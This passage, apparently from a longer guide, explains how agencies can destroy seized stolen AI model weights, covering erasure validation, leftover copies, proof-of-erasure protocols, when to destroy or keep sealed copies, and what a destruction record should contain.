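According to Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, the revised guide distinguishes verification, which confirms that the operation finished successfully, from validation, which confirms that the data is unrecoverable. After an overwrite, an examiner can read random blocks to look for old data. Reading about 460 blocks gives a 99% chance of finding a 20-gigabyte remnant on a 2-terabyte drive, provided the remnant is somewhere the computer can read. This check doesn't work when the data was erased by deleting its encryption key, because encrypted data looks random whether or not somebody has kept the key.

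### What else has to go

Erasing the thief's drive usually leaves many copies elsewhere. Staeves and colleagues list training checkpoints, backups, version histories and caches among the traces that AI systems leave, and investigators make more copies during their work.

| Material | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Backups and snapshots | Cloud hosts, evidence systems, old tapes | May contain the complete checkpoint |
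| Converted and quantised versions | Model folders of programs such as Ollama and LM Studio | Run on cheaper machines and have different hashes |
| Fine-tuned and merged models | The thief's servers, customers, public model sites | Contain most or part of the stolen model |
| Adapters (small files of changes to a model) | Training folders | Can turn another copy into the thief's version |
| Caches and memory captures | Temporary files, swap space, police images of main memory | May contain whole layers or the encryption key |
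| Examination copies | Laboratory machines, the defence's computer | Often in better condition than the seized copy |
| Reference copies | The court and its experts | The owner's original weights |

Deletion may be harder when other people's property is involved. If an innocent customer merged the stolen weights with its own model, nobody can delete the stolen part without damaging the rest. The Everalbum order avoided this problem by covering any model built even partly with the data. The same wording in a weights case would cover merged models, and might cover a model that the thief trained on the stolen model's answers. A judge should decide explicitly whether the order covers such models, and give the affected customers a hearing.

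### Proving erasure by filling the memory

A cloud host may not want to burn an expensive server that once held stolen weights. A proof-of-erasure protocol could let it show that the machine no longer has room for them. In these protocols, the machine is the prover and an outside computer is the verifier. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as a moment when the prover's entire writable memory matches data held by the verifier. A basic version works as follows:

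1. The verifier finds out how much writable memory the machine has, M bits in total.
2. It generates M random bits and sends them to the machine.
3. The machine stores them, which overwrites everything it held.
4. When all the data has arrived, the verifier asks for it back.
5. The verifier compares the reply with what it sent.

The order matters because a machine that could reply during the transfer might return each piece as it arrived and store none of them. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that secretly keeps w bits of the weights has room for only M − w bits of the verifier's data. It has to guess the rest, and its chance of success is

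2⁻ʷ

To keep even one kilobyte, the machine would have to guess 8,000 random bits. To spare the machine from returning all the data, the verifier can send it a fresh secret number at the end and ask for a hash of that number together with everything in memory. The machine needs all the data to calculate the right answer but sends back only a few bytes.

The proof depends on the verifier knowing about all the machine's storage. A second drive hidden behind a panel would defeat it, as would the spare cells in a solid-state drive. The machine could also cheat by forwarding the random data to an accomplice, who would calculate the reply while the machine kept the weights. Most protocols of this kind therefore require the machine to be cut off from outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols with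 proofs that they are secure even with an accomplice, as long as the machine's connection to the accomplice is relatively slow. Data-centre networks are very fast, so a verifier should still unplug every network cable except the one connecting the machine to the verifier.

Researchers have developed these protocols mainly to remove malware from cheap connected devices such as sensors. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) reported the first practical tests in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. They found existing protocols feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting. The protocols would be much harder to use on an AI server. A server with 30 terabytes of drives, 2 terabytes of main memory and about 1 terabyte of accelerator memory would need more than seven hours just to receive the random data at 10 gigabits per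 second. The verifier would also have to account for storage in network cards and control chips.

Police who already hold the drive can destroy it in a furnace, which is simpler and more convincing than memory filling. Memory filling is more useful when the holder will not give up the hardware, for example if a foreign company agrees to delete a model but not to let inspectors take its servers. It cannot show whether anyone copied the model to another machine before the test.

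### When to destroy the weights

Agencies normally destroy seized weights after the trial and any appeal. A conviction does not by itself settle who owns the drive. The court can order forfeiture, which transfers property connected with a crime to the government, but others with a claim to the property can object first. If a cloud host wants its server back, the agency should purge the drives or pay for replacements. Federal agencies also have to check their record-keeping duties, because US law restricts the destruction of federal records.

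Destroying the copy earlier makes sense if the agency cannot guard it, for instance because its only secure room has flooded or an employee has tried to steal the weights. The agency should first ask whether another agency can take them. If none can, it should get the judge's approval and let the defence check the hashes and make any measurements it needs. The agency could keep a few of the weight matrices for later comparison. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection before investigators knew what they would want to test, and an agency in a hurry could easily make the same mistake with an altered model.

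The legal risk in the United States depends partly on motive. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that losing evidence that might have helped the defence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Asking the judge before destroying the weights is good evidence of good faith. Evidence that plainly supports the defendant's innocence has stronger protection, so an agency should not destroy weights that appear to differ from the owner's.

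### Whether to keep one sealed copy

A sealed copy would allow a retrial or a new examination with better methods. If a modified version of the model attacks a hospital years later, investigators could compare it with the thief's version and perhaps link the two.

Against this, somebody could steal the sealed copy, or the government could be tempted to use it. If the chance of theft is r each year, the chance of at least one theft in t years is

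1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

At 1% a year, the cumulative risk of theft reaches almost 10% after ten years. A theft does less harm as time passes because public models improve, and a ten-year-old checkpoint may offer a thief little that isn't already publicly available. The danger is greatest during the trial and appeal, when the agency usually has to keep the weights anyway.

If every hash matches the owner's reference copy, the agency should keep the hashes and destroy the weights, provided the owner promises the court to preserve its copy. If the thief altered the model, the agency can keep only the differences:

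D = W_thief − W_owner

Nobody can normally run D without the owner's weights. The developers of Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA, published their model this way in 2023 so that users would need Meta's weights as well. The method is unsafe if the thief averaged the stolen model with a public one, because then

D = ½(W_public − W_owner), so W_owner = W_public − 2D

and anyone with D could calculate the stolen weights. The agency should encrypt the differences in every case and have an examiner check for merging before treating them as less sensitive than the full model.

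The agency has the strongest case for keeping a complete sealed copy when the model was captured from a hostile laboratory, since there may be no owner willing to supply another. It should set a date to review that decision so that the copy is not kept only because everyone forgot about it.

### The destruction record

The revised NIST guide's certificate covers the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, and the method and technique of erasure, according to Blancco. This is enough for an old office computer. For stolen weights, the record should also cover the files, the legal decision and any copies that remain:

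- the final hash of the checkpoint, and the hashes of every converted or altered version;
- the manufacturer, model and serial number of each device, with its entry in the custody log;
- the court order or other authority, and the names of those who had a chance to object;
- the method, software version, start and finish times, and any errors;
- the location of every copy of the encryption key, and how and when someone destroyed it;
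- the name of the person who did the work and of an independent witness who checked it;
- anything the agency has kept, with the reason, the holder and the next review date;
- any copies that investigators know or suspect are still missing.

Both people should sign the record under penalty of perjury, and each should swear only to what they saw. The witness can confirm that a particular drive melted, but not that the thief had no others.

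The agency should keep the record after the weights are gone and check it against the custody log. The number of copies in the log should equal the number destroyed plus the number kept. Suppose the log lists seven copies: the thief's drive, a forensic image, a working copy, a converted copy, a copy on the examination machine, a cloud snapshot and a backup of that snapshot. If the record accounts for only six, nobody should sign it until somebody finds the seventh or lists it as missing.
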